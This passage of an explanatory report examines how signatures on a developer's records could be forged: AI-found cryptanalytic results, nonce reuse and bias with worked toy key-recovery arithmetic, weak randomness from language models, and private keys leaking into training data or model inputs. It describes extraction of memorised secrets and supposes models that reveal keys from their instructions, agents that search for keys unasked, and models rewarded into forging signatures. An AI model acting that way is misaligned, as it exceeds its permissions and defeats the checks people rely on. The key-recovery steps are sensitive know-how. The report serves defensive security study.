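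Even if the proof holds, the saving seems too small to help a forger. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies the method to problems related to ML-DSA. It lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart. The method divides the exponent in the running time, which would otherwise be proportional to the input size N, by about √(log N). With logarithms to base 2, that factor is only 4 for an input of size 65,536 and doesn't reach 8 until the size is 2^64.

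A direct attack on a signature check would do worse. Rewriting an RSA check as 3-SAT would take millions of variables, because the formula has to represent every step of the arithmetic. Even after dividing an exponent of several million by 4 or 5, the attack would take far more work than guessing the signature's 2,048 bits. Smart doesn't claim a practical attack, and says the method would start to have an advantage only at astronomical sizes.

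Knodel makes a similar point about P and NP. Even a proof that P = NP would threaten signatures only if it led to a method fast enough to break keys of the sizes people use. If the method's running time grew as the hundredth power of the key length, a 2048-bit key would still be safe in practice.

### RSA and the 896-bit record

RSA's security depends on how hard it is to factor N. In September 2026, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number with 270 decimal digits. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that he had help from Claude and used up to 2,048 graphics processors. An international team had factored an 829-bit number in 2020.

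The amount of hardware suggests a large conventional computation, with no new shortcut. The best published method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. Its standard running-time formula implies that a 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work to factor as RSA-896, so keys of that size are too weak to rely on. A 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

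Claude may have made it easier for one engineer to organise the computation, but this kind of help doesn't change how quickly the amount of computation needed grows with key length. To threaten 2048-bit keys on ordinary computers, a model would have to find a much better factoring method. Rumours spread in November that AI companies had made such discoveries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a forthcoming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use, and that he had also heard rumours of more dangerous ones. Anthropic's lattice papers came out three days later and fit his description of the theoretical breakthrough. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) found no public evidence of a practical break to support the other rumours.

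Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet company Ledger, predicted that no cryptanalysis on an ordinary computer will break RSA or elliptic curves at real key sizes. His confidence rests on a long history of failed attempts, which is also the main reason to trust RSA. But no proof rules out a fast factoring method. The failed attempts are evidence of how hard people have looked for one, and AI could extend that search considerably.

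### Elliptic curves and quantum computers

ECDSA needs much shorter keys than RSA because nobody knows a method like the number field sieve for elliptic curves. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best known attack by an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. AI has not visibly changed this. Smart's document cites a preprint on the elliptic-curve logarithm, but the preprint uses the same theorem as the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so any saving from that theorem would probably be slight here too.

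In 1994, Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that would break both ECDSA and RSA without any AI. It works by finding how often a sequence repeats. With the toy RSA key, the powers of 3 modulo 3233 repeat every 260 steps. Halfway through, 3^130 leaves the remainder 794. The numbers on either side of 794 are 793, which shares the factor 61 with 3233, and 795, which shares the factor 53, and the private key is easy to compute from these two factors.

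An ordinary computer can do every part of this quickly except finding the 260. With a real key, the sequence is far too long to follow step by step, but a quantum computer could find its length efficiently. For ECDSA, the algorithm finds a similar repetition among points on the curve, which reveals the private key.

In *Prepping for post-quantum*, Patton and Schwabe (2025) expect a large enough quantum computer to break all the public-key cryptography widely used at the time. No such machine exists yet, but estimates of how large it must be have fallen. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits, its basic units, could factor a 2048-bit number in under a week. Elliptic-curve keys usually take fewer qubits to break than RSA keys because they are shorter.

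A language model can't run Shor's algorithm on ordinary chips, since simulating the quantum steps would take exponentially long. It could still make an attack possible sooner by finding ways to run the algorithm on a smaller quantum computer, or by helping engineers build a larger one.

An attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, but a forged signature is useful only if someone still trusts the key when the attacker forges it. The developer could therefore replace an ECDSA key before such a computer exists and sign the old records again. If any records still depended on the old key, anyone who had recovered its private key could sign a false record and backdate it.

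### Hash-based signatures

SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions. It builds on Lamport's signatures, using trees of keys so that the holder can sign many messages. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to find inputs that produce particular hashes, rather than factor a number or find hidden structure in a lattice.

Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* confirms that the new lattice attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA. Shor's algorithm doesn't help an attacker either, because a good hash function has no repetition for it to find. The best general quantum attack is Grover's search, which needs about the square root of the usual number of tries, so a search of 2^256 possibilities would take about 2^128 steps. Designers can make up for this with longer hashes.

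SLH-DSA also relies on fewer assumptions than RSA, ECDSA and ML-DSA. Those three schemes hash the message before signing it, so they need both a secure hash function and a second hard problem. A serious flaw in the hash function could therefore damage all four schemes, but a fast factoring method or a better lattice attack would not affect SLH-DSA.

AI has made some progress against hash functions, but not against the ones in SLH-DSA. Anthropic reports a less than tenfold improvement in attacks on SHA-1, the old hash function exploited in the PGP forgery. In CryptanalysisBench, Mythos 5 broke a heavily weakened version of Gravity-SPHINCS, another hash-based signature scheme, but Fluri and colleagues don't expect attacks on weakened versions to work on the originals. Neither result makes SLH-DSA signatures easier to forge.

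### Do the standard assumptions still hold?

An assumption can fail in theory and still hold in practice, or the reverse. The running time of Anthropic's quantum algorithm, n^(log n) in its simplest form, eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm doesn't count as an efficient attacker in the unforgeability game. The assumption behind ML-DSA therefore still holds even in theory, though cryptographers had believed something much stronger.

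A scheme can lose a lot of security and still meet the same definition, as HAWK did. Recovering a HAWK key still takes exponential time after the attack, so in theory the problem still counts as hard. But the attack halved the exponent, which was enough to make the scheme uncompetitive.

| Scheme | Status on 5 December 2026 | Results published in 2026 | Effect on the cost of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
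| HAWK | Withdrawn candidate | Hidden symmetry found by Mythos Preview | Roughly halved the exponent |
| ML-DSA | Standard | Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | None at standard sizes |
| RSA, 2048 bits or more | Standard | Factorisation of RSA-896 | None |
| ECDSA, 256 bits | Standard | No practical attack | None on ordinary computers |
| SLH-DSA | Standard | Attack on a weakened relative | None |

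The standards have survived in part because they are older or more conservative than HAWK. HAWK's designers told Leiden University that they had pushed for maximum efficiency and gone one step too far. NIST's process is supposed to find such mistakes before anyone depends on the scheme, and human researchers had already eliminated many candidates this way. AI makes the process faster, which should produce better standards, but it also gives attackers an easier way to examine schemes that never went through this kind of review.

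### What the US government has not disclosed

The published record may be incomplete. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography currently in use. In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that these advances pose no immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography.

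The statement doesn't name the companies or algorithms. It doesn't say whether the discoveries concern signatures or encryption, whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, or what resources an attack would take. "Immediate and widespread" is a narrow reassurance, since an attack that took large resources or worked only on certain keys could be neither immediate nor widespread and still matter to some users.

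The agencies might mean Anthropic's lattice papers, published two days before, since some systems already use ML-DSA and its companion encryption standard, ML-KEM. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed on "something" and couldn't yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The lattice papers were already public by then, so he was probably referring to another result or to an unpublished extension of that work.

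The official advice hints at which schemes are at risk. On the same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that websites commonly use. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards. They would be unlikely to recommend those standards if they knew of a practical attack on them, so any undisclosed weakness more likely affects older schemes.

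This is only an inference, and the NSA had reasons to press for the change before any AI discovery. An executive order from June already required the most important federal systems to adopt post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

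## How do weak random numbers give a private key away?

Nobody has published a practical way to forge ECDSA signatures on an ordinary computer when the signing program works correctly, but a faulty program can leak the private key through its signatures. Each ECDSA signature uses a nonce, a number that must be secret, unpredictable and never reused. If the program uses the same nonce for two records, anyone who can check both signatures can calculate the private key. The developer's model would be in this position because it has the records, their signatures and the public key.

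This doesn't contradict the proofs of unforgeability, which assume that the signer picks random numbers as the scheme specifies.

### Two signatures with the same nonce

To sign a record with the hash h, the key holder picks a nonce k and uses it to choose a point on the elliptic curve. One coordinate of that point gives the number r. She then calculates

s = (h + r·d)/k mod n,

where d is her private key and n is a public number that comes with the curve. The signature is the pair (r, s).

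A checker knows h, r, s and n, but not the nonce k or the private key d. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, so every possible nonce would fit with some private key. A second signature adds an equation, but its new nonce adds another unknown. If both signatures use the same nonce, the two equations have only two unknowns, and the checker can solve them with school algebra.

This example uses n = 101, d = 37, k = 15 and r = 20, which make the arithmetic easy but don't come from a real curve. The holder signs a record with the hash 40. She calculates 40 + 20 × 37 = 780 and divides by 15 modulo 101. This is the same as multiplying by 27, because 15 × 27 = 405, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. The result is s = 52. She then signs a record with the hash 73, using the same nonce, and gets s = 34.

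The forger notices that r is 20 in both signatures, so the nonce must have repeated. When he subtracts one equation from the other, the part with the private key cancels out:

k = (40 − 73)/(52 − 34) = 15 mod 101.

He puts this back into the first equation:

d = (52 × 15 − 40)/20 = 37 mod 101.

He can now sign anything. For a false record with the hash 60, he calculates (60 + 740)/15 = 87 mod 101, and the signature (20, 87) passes the check. With a real 256-bit key, the same steps take a fraction of a second. In their conference slides, Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2021) give a similar formula for Schnorr-type signatures, which include the widely used Ed25519.

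Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which used ECDSA to make sure it ran only approved software. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that it had recovered Sony's signing keys. The group calculated them from signatures Sony had already published on every console, according to why-how's *Why ECDSA nonce reuse leaks the private key*. Grieu (2011) explained in an online discussion that Sony had used the same secret random number in several signatures. Within days, another hacker published the console's root key, which let anyone sign any program as if it came from Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

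### A few predictable bits are enough

Nonces can be dangerous even if they never repeat. An attacker who knows that they all fall in a narrow range can use each signature to rule out some private keys.

Suppose the toy signer only uses nonces from 1 to 15. The attacker takes the signature (20, 52) on the hash 40 and works out which nonce each possible private key implies. Only 15 of the 100 possible keys imply a nonce in the right range, so he rules out the other 85. The holder then signs the hash 73 with the nonce 6, which gives the signature (51, 91). Of the 15 remaining keys, only 37 and 97 imply a nonce from 1 to 15 for this signature. The attacker checks both against the public key to see which is right.

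With a real key, there are too many candidates to list, but *Biased Nonce Sense* describes how to find the key with lattice methods. The attacker looks for the one private key that makes all the nonces unusually small, which cryptographers call the hidden number problem. Solving it amounts to finding a short vector in a lattice.

PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, had a bias of this kind until 2024. It affected ECDSA keys on P-521, a curve that needs 521-bit nonces. Bäumer (2024) reported in *CVE-2024-31497* that the first nine bits of every nonce were zero, and that about 60 signatures were enough to recover the private key. This fits the arithmetic, since each signature reveals nine bits and 521/9 is about 58. The lattice has roughly one dimension per signature, so the search is much easier than the 129-dimensional search that broke HAWK-256.

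An attacker could collect the signatures by running a server that the victim logged in to, or from public code repositories if the victim had used the key to sign changes to software. LRQA, a security company, notes that the affected versions covered seven years. Installing the corrected version didn't protect existing keys, because anyone with about 60 old signatures from a key could still recover it. Bäumer therefore told users to revoke every P-521 key they had used with PuTTY.

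The developer would face the same problem if her signing program's random numbers were biased. A model with access to a few hundred old records might then have enough signatures to recover the key, even if it had never checked any of them.

### Calculating the nonce from the message

The usual remedy is to calculate each nonce from the private key and the message, so that signing doesn't need new random numbers. Different messages then get unrelated nonces. Signing the same message twice gives the same signature, so an attacker learns nothing new.

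PuTTY already calculated its nonces, but it used a 512-bit hash, which is nine bits too short for P-521 and left a bias. RFC 6979, a specification from 2013, avoids this by feeding the private key and the message's hash into HMAC repeatedly until it has enough bits, and discarding any result that is too large. Ed25519 makes a calculated nonce part of the scheme. It reduces a 512-bit hash to a number of about 252 bits, and the hash is so much longer than the result that no usable bias remains. PuTTY's maintainers said Ed25519 keys were not affected, according to Help Net Security's *PuTTY vulnerability can be exploited to recover private keys (CVE-2024-31497)*.

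Calculated nonces can still fail if the hardware makes an error. Suppose a device signs the same record twice, and during the second run a voltage glitch changes the hash after the nonce has been calculated. The two signatures then share a nonce but have different hashes, and an attacker who can work out what changed can recover the key. Some programs therefore mix fresh random bits into the nonce calculation.

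The checker can't tell how the signer chose the nonce, because a signature with a badly chosen nonce is still valid. Badly chosen nonces may have contributed to the theft of about $30 million from Upbit, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2025. While investigating, Upbit found a flaw in its wallet software. Its chief executive said that someone studying the exchange's public transactions could have inferred private keys, as Crowdfund Insider's *Upbit Claims Audit of Recent Hack Identified Wallet Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports.

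Kim (2025) quotes a Korean expert who thinks the Upbit thieves exploited slightly biased nonces in millions of signatures on the Solana network. Solana uses Ed25519, so if he is right, the wallet software can't have followed Ed25519's standard procedure for making nonces. Nominis' *Was North Korea behind the Upbit Hack?* says this explanation fits what is known about the theft, but that nobody has confirmed it.

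### Keys made with too little randomness

A good nonce doesn't help if an attacker can guess the private key itself. In 2006, a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from its copy of OpenSSL because a testing tool had flagged it. The code had mixed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without it, the only input that varied was the process number, which had at most 32,768 values.

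For nearly two years, each type of Debian machine could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys of a given kind and length. An attacker could generate them all in advance and look up the private key that matched any of their public keys. Even a DSA key generated properly on another system became unsafe if its owner had signed with it on an affected machine, because DSA, an older scheme, uses nonces much as ECDSA does. When Debian announced the flaw in May 2008, it advised users to treat all such keys as compromised.

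RSA keys can also fail when two devices choose the same prime. Suppose two devices have the toy public keys 3233 and 3763. A long enough key is hard to factor, but anyone can find the largest number that divides both keys. Euclid's algorithm finds it by taking remainders. Dividing 3763 by 3233 leaves 530, dividing 3233 by 530 leaves 53, and 53 divides 530 exactly. Both keys are therefore divisible by the prime 53, and dividing by it gives the other primes, 61 and 71. The attacker needs only the two public keys and no signatures.

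*Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the public keys of servers across the internet. It found that 0.75% of the certificates for TLS, the protocol that secures websites, shared keys because the devices had too little randomness when they generated the keys. Other keys shared only a prime, which let the researchers factor about 0.5% of the RSA keys used for secure websites, according to *Weak keys remain widespread in network devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger). Only small network devices such as routers were affected. Such a device often makes its keys when it is first switched on, before it has collected much unpredictable data, so two devices can choose the same first prime but different second primes.

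These failures continued for years. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA* examined over 313,000 ECDSA certificates from Cisco's ASA security devices and recovered some of the private keys.

### Copies of the same machine

Companies often run AI agents inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a program can save and copy. If a company starts many machines from one saved copy, they all start with the same memory, which may include the state of a random number generator. Two agents could then get the same random numbers.

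Suppose two copies of a signing program each pick the nonce 15, and one signs the hash 40 while the other signs 73. Each copy has used the nonce only once, but together they have produced the two signatures from the first example, and anyone who sees both can calculate the key. In 2010, Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek exposed a web server's DSA signing key this way by restoring a saved copy of the server.

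Newer operating systems can detect when someone has copied the machine and then add fresh random data, but a program that keeps its own generator in memory may not. Even then, calculating the nonce from the message protects the signatures, because the two hashes differ. It doesn't protect new keys, since both machines might generate the same one, so the company should add fresh randomness to each copy before it makes a key.

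### Random numbers chosen by a language model

A language model is a poor source of random numbers because its training makes some answers much more likely than others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this by asking a model to choose uniformly at random, 200 times for each type of value.

| Requested value | Most common answer | Share of answers |
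|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% |

When the model was told not to pick 42, it picked 37 instead 52% of the time. Five other families of models also picked some numbers more often than others.

The toy ECDSA scheme needs a nonce from 1 to 100, the same range as in the first test. If this model chose the nonces, two signatures would use the same nonce at least 61% of the time. A forger wouldn't have to wait for a repeat, because he could guess that the nonce was 42, calculate the private key from one signature and check it against the public key. His guess would be right 78% of the time.

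Longer strings have the same problem, though they look more random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), each model wrote 1,000 "random" strings of 16 characters. Every model used some characters significantly more often than others.

In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones. It used the frequency of each character in each position to estimate that a 16-character password had about 27 bits of randomness, compared with 98 for a truly random one. The passwords were even less safe than this estimate suggests, because one of them came up 18 times. An attacker who tried that one first would succeed 36% of the time. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely, but raising it to the maximum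 Claude allows made no clear difference.

No model in these tests was asked for a private key or a full-length nonce. A 256-bit key can vary more than a password, but it has to be almost perfectly random to be safe, and nothing in these results suggests that a model could generate one that random.

An agent can avoid the problem by running a command that gets random data from the operating system, but it doesn't always do so. Irregular found that the coding agent Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, usually ran such a command when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. With the older Opus 4.5, it usually made one up even when asked to "generate" it. This change suggests that newer models may be more reliable, and it supports a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, that the problem is fixable.

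The user may never see the value the agent made up. In one of Irregular's examples, a coding agent wrote a default access key into a program, in which digits and letters mostly alternated. If a developer used a string like this as an HMAC key, an attacker with one genuine record and its tag could test guesses on his own computer until he found the key, and then forge tags for any record.

### Random numbers in code that models write

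Models more often write a program that generates random numbers than choose the numbers themselves. Such a program can fail in a different way, by producing numbers that are evenly spread but predictable. Python's standard `random` module, for example, is suitable for simulations, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive full 32-bit outputs can calculate all the later ones. Security programs should use the `secrets` module, which gets its randomness from the operating system.

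Models may learn from ordinary scientific code to generate random numbers in a way that is unsafe for keys. According to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), people usually get random samples with a language model by having it write Python code that calls a numerical library such as `numpy.random`. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) adds that such code commonly sets the generator's starting value, or seed, to a fixed number. Scientists do this so that others can repeat their results. If a program uses a fixed seed to make a private key, everyone who runs it gets the same key.

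Three studies looked for such mistakes in code that models wrote, and their results differ a lot. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Among 3,032 conversations with code that generated random numbers, it found only 17 cases of a weak generator used for a security purpose. The paper describes this as much better than the results for other types of flaw. But the 3,032 conversations include programs such as games and simulations, where a weak generator does no harm. The paper doesn't report how many of the programs needed secure random numbers, so the failure rate among those could be much higher.

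*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) evaluates 240 encryption programs that three language models wrote in Rust. Only 56 compiled. None of those used a weak random source, but one reused a nonce and another contained a fixed key. The prompts named a specific encryption library, and some told the model exactly which secure function to call, so the task was easier than it might be in practice. Elsayed and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to signatures.

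*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results. The researchers gave seven models 150 cryptographic tasks in Python, with three versions of each prompt, and collected 2,250 programs per model. Depending on the model, between 56% and 89% of the programs had at least one flaw. Asking explicitly for secure code lowered the overall rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%. GPT-4o judged the programs, and it was right about 86% of the time on a sample of 210 that the researchers checked. The paper calls randomness errors common but doesn't give a separate rate for them, so the high totals may mostly reflect other flaws, such as missing authentication.

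None of the three studies reports how often models choose ECDSA nonces badly. The risk is probably small when a model's program calls an established signature library, because the library chooses the nonce. It is larger when the model writes the signing algorithm itself, perhaps by copying a textbook example with a fixed nonce. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every signature would still pass verification.

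A weak generator can also cause repeats that a short test would miss. If a program starts a new generator from a 32-bit seed for each signature, two signatures will probably share a nonce after about 77,000 signatures. An attacker who knows how the program works can try all 4.3 billion seeds on a single signature instead of waiting for a repeat.

The developer can avoid most of these problems by using Ed25519 from an established library and having the operating system generate the private key. Some hardware that stores keys can also generate them. A model can write the code that calls the library, but it should never choose the key or the nonce.

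## How can a private key get into what a model learns or reads?

Nobody can guess a private key made with good random numbers, but the key is text that people and programs can copy. A 256-bit ECDSA key fits in 64 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). A model may memorise those characters if a file containing them is in its training data, and it can copy them if they appear in the text it is working on.

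### Keys in public code and web pages

Language models learn from web pages and public code, where people often leave passwords and keys by mistake. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) describes how Truffle Security searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. Its 2.67 billion pages contained 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages. About 63% were on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

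Leon counts a secret only if it works when used to log in to its service. Many signing keys have no service to log in to, and he gives no separate figure for private keys, so little can be inferred about them from his total. He also searched the raw archive, which developers usually filter before training.

Public code gives a better count. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that people added 28,649,024 new secrets to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of unencrypted private keys among them at close to 430,000, or about 1.5%. Most of the others are passwords and access tokens, including the 1,275,105 secrets for AI services that GitGuardian found.

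Private keys have several uses. Ferry and colleagues matched 42,690 of 945,560 different keys that had leaked since 2021 to website certificates. Among the rest, they found keys for logging in to servers, running private networks and signing web tokens, as well as keys from tests and documentation. They don't say how many of the keys sign documents or records, as the developer's key does.

AI coding tools may be adding to the leaks. daily.dev's *GitGuardian Reports an 81% Surge of AI Service Leaks* gives a leak rate of 3.2% for code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for public changes generally. This doesn't show that the tool caused the higher rate, because its users may write different kinds of programs or have less experience.

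### When a model memorises a random string

A model can often predict the next word of an ordinary sentence from the patterns of the language, but it has to memorise the characters of a random key.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes planting a random nine-digit number in a small network's training text, then checking how highly the network ranked that number among the billion possibilities. After three passes through the text, an attacker with access to the network would have needed over 100 times fewer guesses to find it. That is a serious leak for a nine-digit number, but the same improvement for a 256-bit key would still leave about 2^249 guesses, so a forger could use the key only if the model had memorized nearly all of it.

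Models have memorised strings as long as some private keys. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 reproduced an 87-character random string that appeared ten times in the training data, all in one document. In a related test with web links, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured more precisely how memorization depends on model size, repetition in the training data and prompt length. The researchers gave the GPT-Neo models passages from their own training data and checked whether the models continued them exactly for 50 tokens. Making a model ten times larger raised the share it continued correctly by 19 percentage points. Passages repeated more often in the training data were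 easier to recover, but the models also reproduced some that were repeated only a few times. The largest model continued 33% of the passages correctly when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when prompted with 450.

These percentages don't apply to keys, because most of the passages were ordinary text and the sample favoured repeated ones. But prompt length still matters to a forger. If he has the configuration file that once contained the key, he can prompt the model with the surrounding lines, which should work better than asking for the key.

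Later models also memorise random strings. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes extracting over 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for $200. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reliably write out a random hexadecimal string from BIG-bench, a collection of AI tests, and *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports the same of Claude Opus 4.5. BIG-bench includes the string so that AI developers can recognise the tests and leave them out of training. Other test collections and blog posts have since copied it, so it probably appears far more often than a typical leaked key.

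A key that leaked once is a harder case. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens of text with planted secrets. A password that appeared once was easier to recover when there was less other training text, and models could forget secrets that didn't appear again. Leading models train on much more text, which should dilute a single key further, but they are also much larger, which helps them memorise.

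The most direct evidence about leaked credentials comes from *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026). Zhao, Jiang and colleagues show six access keys they obtained from Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which they also found on GitHub. A model is very unlikely to invent a key that already exists, so this is good evidence of memorisation. They didn't test whether the keys still worked, and six examples don't show how often models reproduce real keys.

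The researchers also trained three smaller models on 100 access keys from each of five companies. When they took each model's most likely continuation, they recovered 51 to 59 of the 100 Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the 100 OpenAI keys. The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the type of key, and the study didn't include private signing keys.

### Training on conversation records

The developer might also train the model further on her own conversation records, some of which could contain a key. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They planted random codes in examples that each had a prompt and a model answer. The training rewarded the model only for predicting the answer, which always contained the code. The prompt also contained the code in some runs but not in others.

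They then hid the code and measured how highly the model ranked it among many alternatives. An exposure of 1 means the code ranked in the top half, 2 means the top quarter, and so on. The maximum exposure means it ranked first.

| Model | Code in the training prompt? | Times the code appeared | Median exposure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 64 | Below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
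| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

When the prompt contained the code, the model learned to copy it and remembered almost nothing, but otherwise it could predict the answer only by memorising the code. A developer therefore has to remove a key from both the users' messages and the model's replies, because removing it only from the messages could make the model more likely to memorise it.

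Other secrets in the training data also affected memorization. For codes that appeared only once in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's training data, median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 when the data also included other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times. A test with one planted code could therefore underestimate how well a model would memorize a key from a dataset with many secrets. The codes in this experiment had four to eight random characters, so a 64-character key might need more repetition.

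### Testing a half-remembered key

A private key with one wrong character is useless for signing. In the toy RSA scheme, suppose a model memorizes the private exponent as 2754 instead of 2753. Its signature on the hash 2790 would be 302 instead of 65. The check turns 302 into 131, not 2790, so the signature fails.

Small error rates therefore add up over a long key. If a model gets each character right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 64 right about 53% of the time. At 95% per character, its chance falls to about 4%.

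But a forger can repair a key that is almost right. For ECDSA, he calculates the public key for each candidate private key and compares it with the real public key. If one of the 64 characters is wrong, he has only 960 candidates to test, since the error could be in any of 64 places and each has 15 other possible characters. The table assumes 20,000 tests per second, which an ordinary laptop can manage.

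| Wrong characters | Candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 453,600 | 23 seconds |
| 3 | 141 million | 2 hours |
| 4 | 32 billion | 19 days |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 18 million years |

The forger can do better if he knows which characters are doubtful. He could ask the model for the key several times and see where its answers differ. If eight characters are doubtful and the rest are correct, there are 16^8 candidates, or about 4.3 billion, and he can test them all in two and a half days.

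An RSA key file is longer, at about 1,700 characters for a 2048-bit key, but the forger doesn't need all of it. The file contains two secret primes of about 170 characters each, and either one is enough to calculate the private key, just as 53 was in the toy example.

Being able to verify signatures helps a forger only if the private key has leaked. Without a leak, he has about 2^256 candidates and no reason to prefer any of them. If he half-remembers a leaked key, he has a short list and can use the public key to find the right entry. He can't test guesses at a password or access token as freely, because he has to send each one to the service, which can block him after a few failures.

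The test needs only the public key and an ordinary program, so the forger gains nothing from a model that can check signatures itself. Ferry and colleagues used the same test on a large scale. They calculated the public key for each leaked private key, hashed it, and looked for a match among the hashes of public keys in website certificates.

A model must forge a signature at least once before rewards can teach it to forge, and a memorised key could also provide that first success. A model that writes the key correctly once in 1,000 tries, and passes it to a signing program, would soon produce a valid signature. The reward for that signature would then make the model more likely to write the same key again.

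### Keys in the text a model works on

A model can copy a key from its input without having memorized it. After training GPT-OSS-20B on prompts that contained the codes, Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced each code with a new one, and the model copied the new one every time. A model with a 64-character key in its input could likewise pass the key to a signing program or give it to a user who signs elsewhere.

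The key could be in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before each conversation. The model then has the key in every conversation. The developer can instruct the model to keep the key secret, but the model may sometimes reveal it anyway.

Users also paste secrets into their messages. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found what looked like real access keys or other credentials in 209 of the ChatGPT conversations they searched for weak random numbers. They searched for labels such as "CLIENT_SECRET", then used a classifier to remove placeholders such as "insert_your_key". The classifier was trained on artificial examples, so some of the 209 may be false alarms.

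Configuration files are another source. The daily.dev summary reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Those files were on public GitHub pages. A developer who pastes a private configuration file into a conversation to ask why a tool won't start gives the model the same kind of secret. None of these counts separates private signing keys from other credentials.

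Error messages and logs can contain a key that nobody meant to write down. A signing program that crashes may print the values it was using, and the developer may then paste the whole message into a conversation to ask what went wrong. A key can also reach the model without anyone pasting it, since a tool that opens a file to find one setting may return the whole file. An agent might also search for keys on its own.

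SANS Internet Storm Center reported that Microsoft's Copilot let users retrieve files from GitHub projects that their owners had briefly left public and later made private. It attributed this to training on those files, but a search tool that stores copies of old pages could have the same effect.

Stored memory can show a model a leaked key again. Suppose a user pastes a private key on Monday, and the developer's software saves the conversation and shows it to the model on Friday. Even if the saved record is signed, the key inside is still readable. If the developer later trains a model on these records, the key can end up in the model's weights.

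An AI company might also collect such text without the developer's knowledge. Zhao and colleagues cite a complaint in which a user alleged that the coding tool ZCode had uploaded complete project histories without clear consent. A project's history can still contain a key that someone deleted from the current version.

### The Microsoft key stolen in 2023

A Microsoft signing key may have leaked through a diagnostic file, though no AI model was involved. In 2023, a group of hackers that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used the stolen key to sign false login tokens, which tell a server who a user is. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's email software didn't check this, so the tokens also worked for organisations' accounts. The group read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department.

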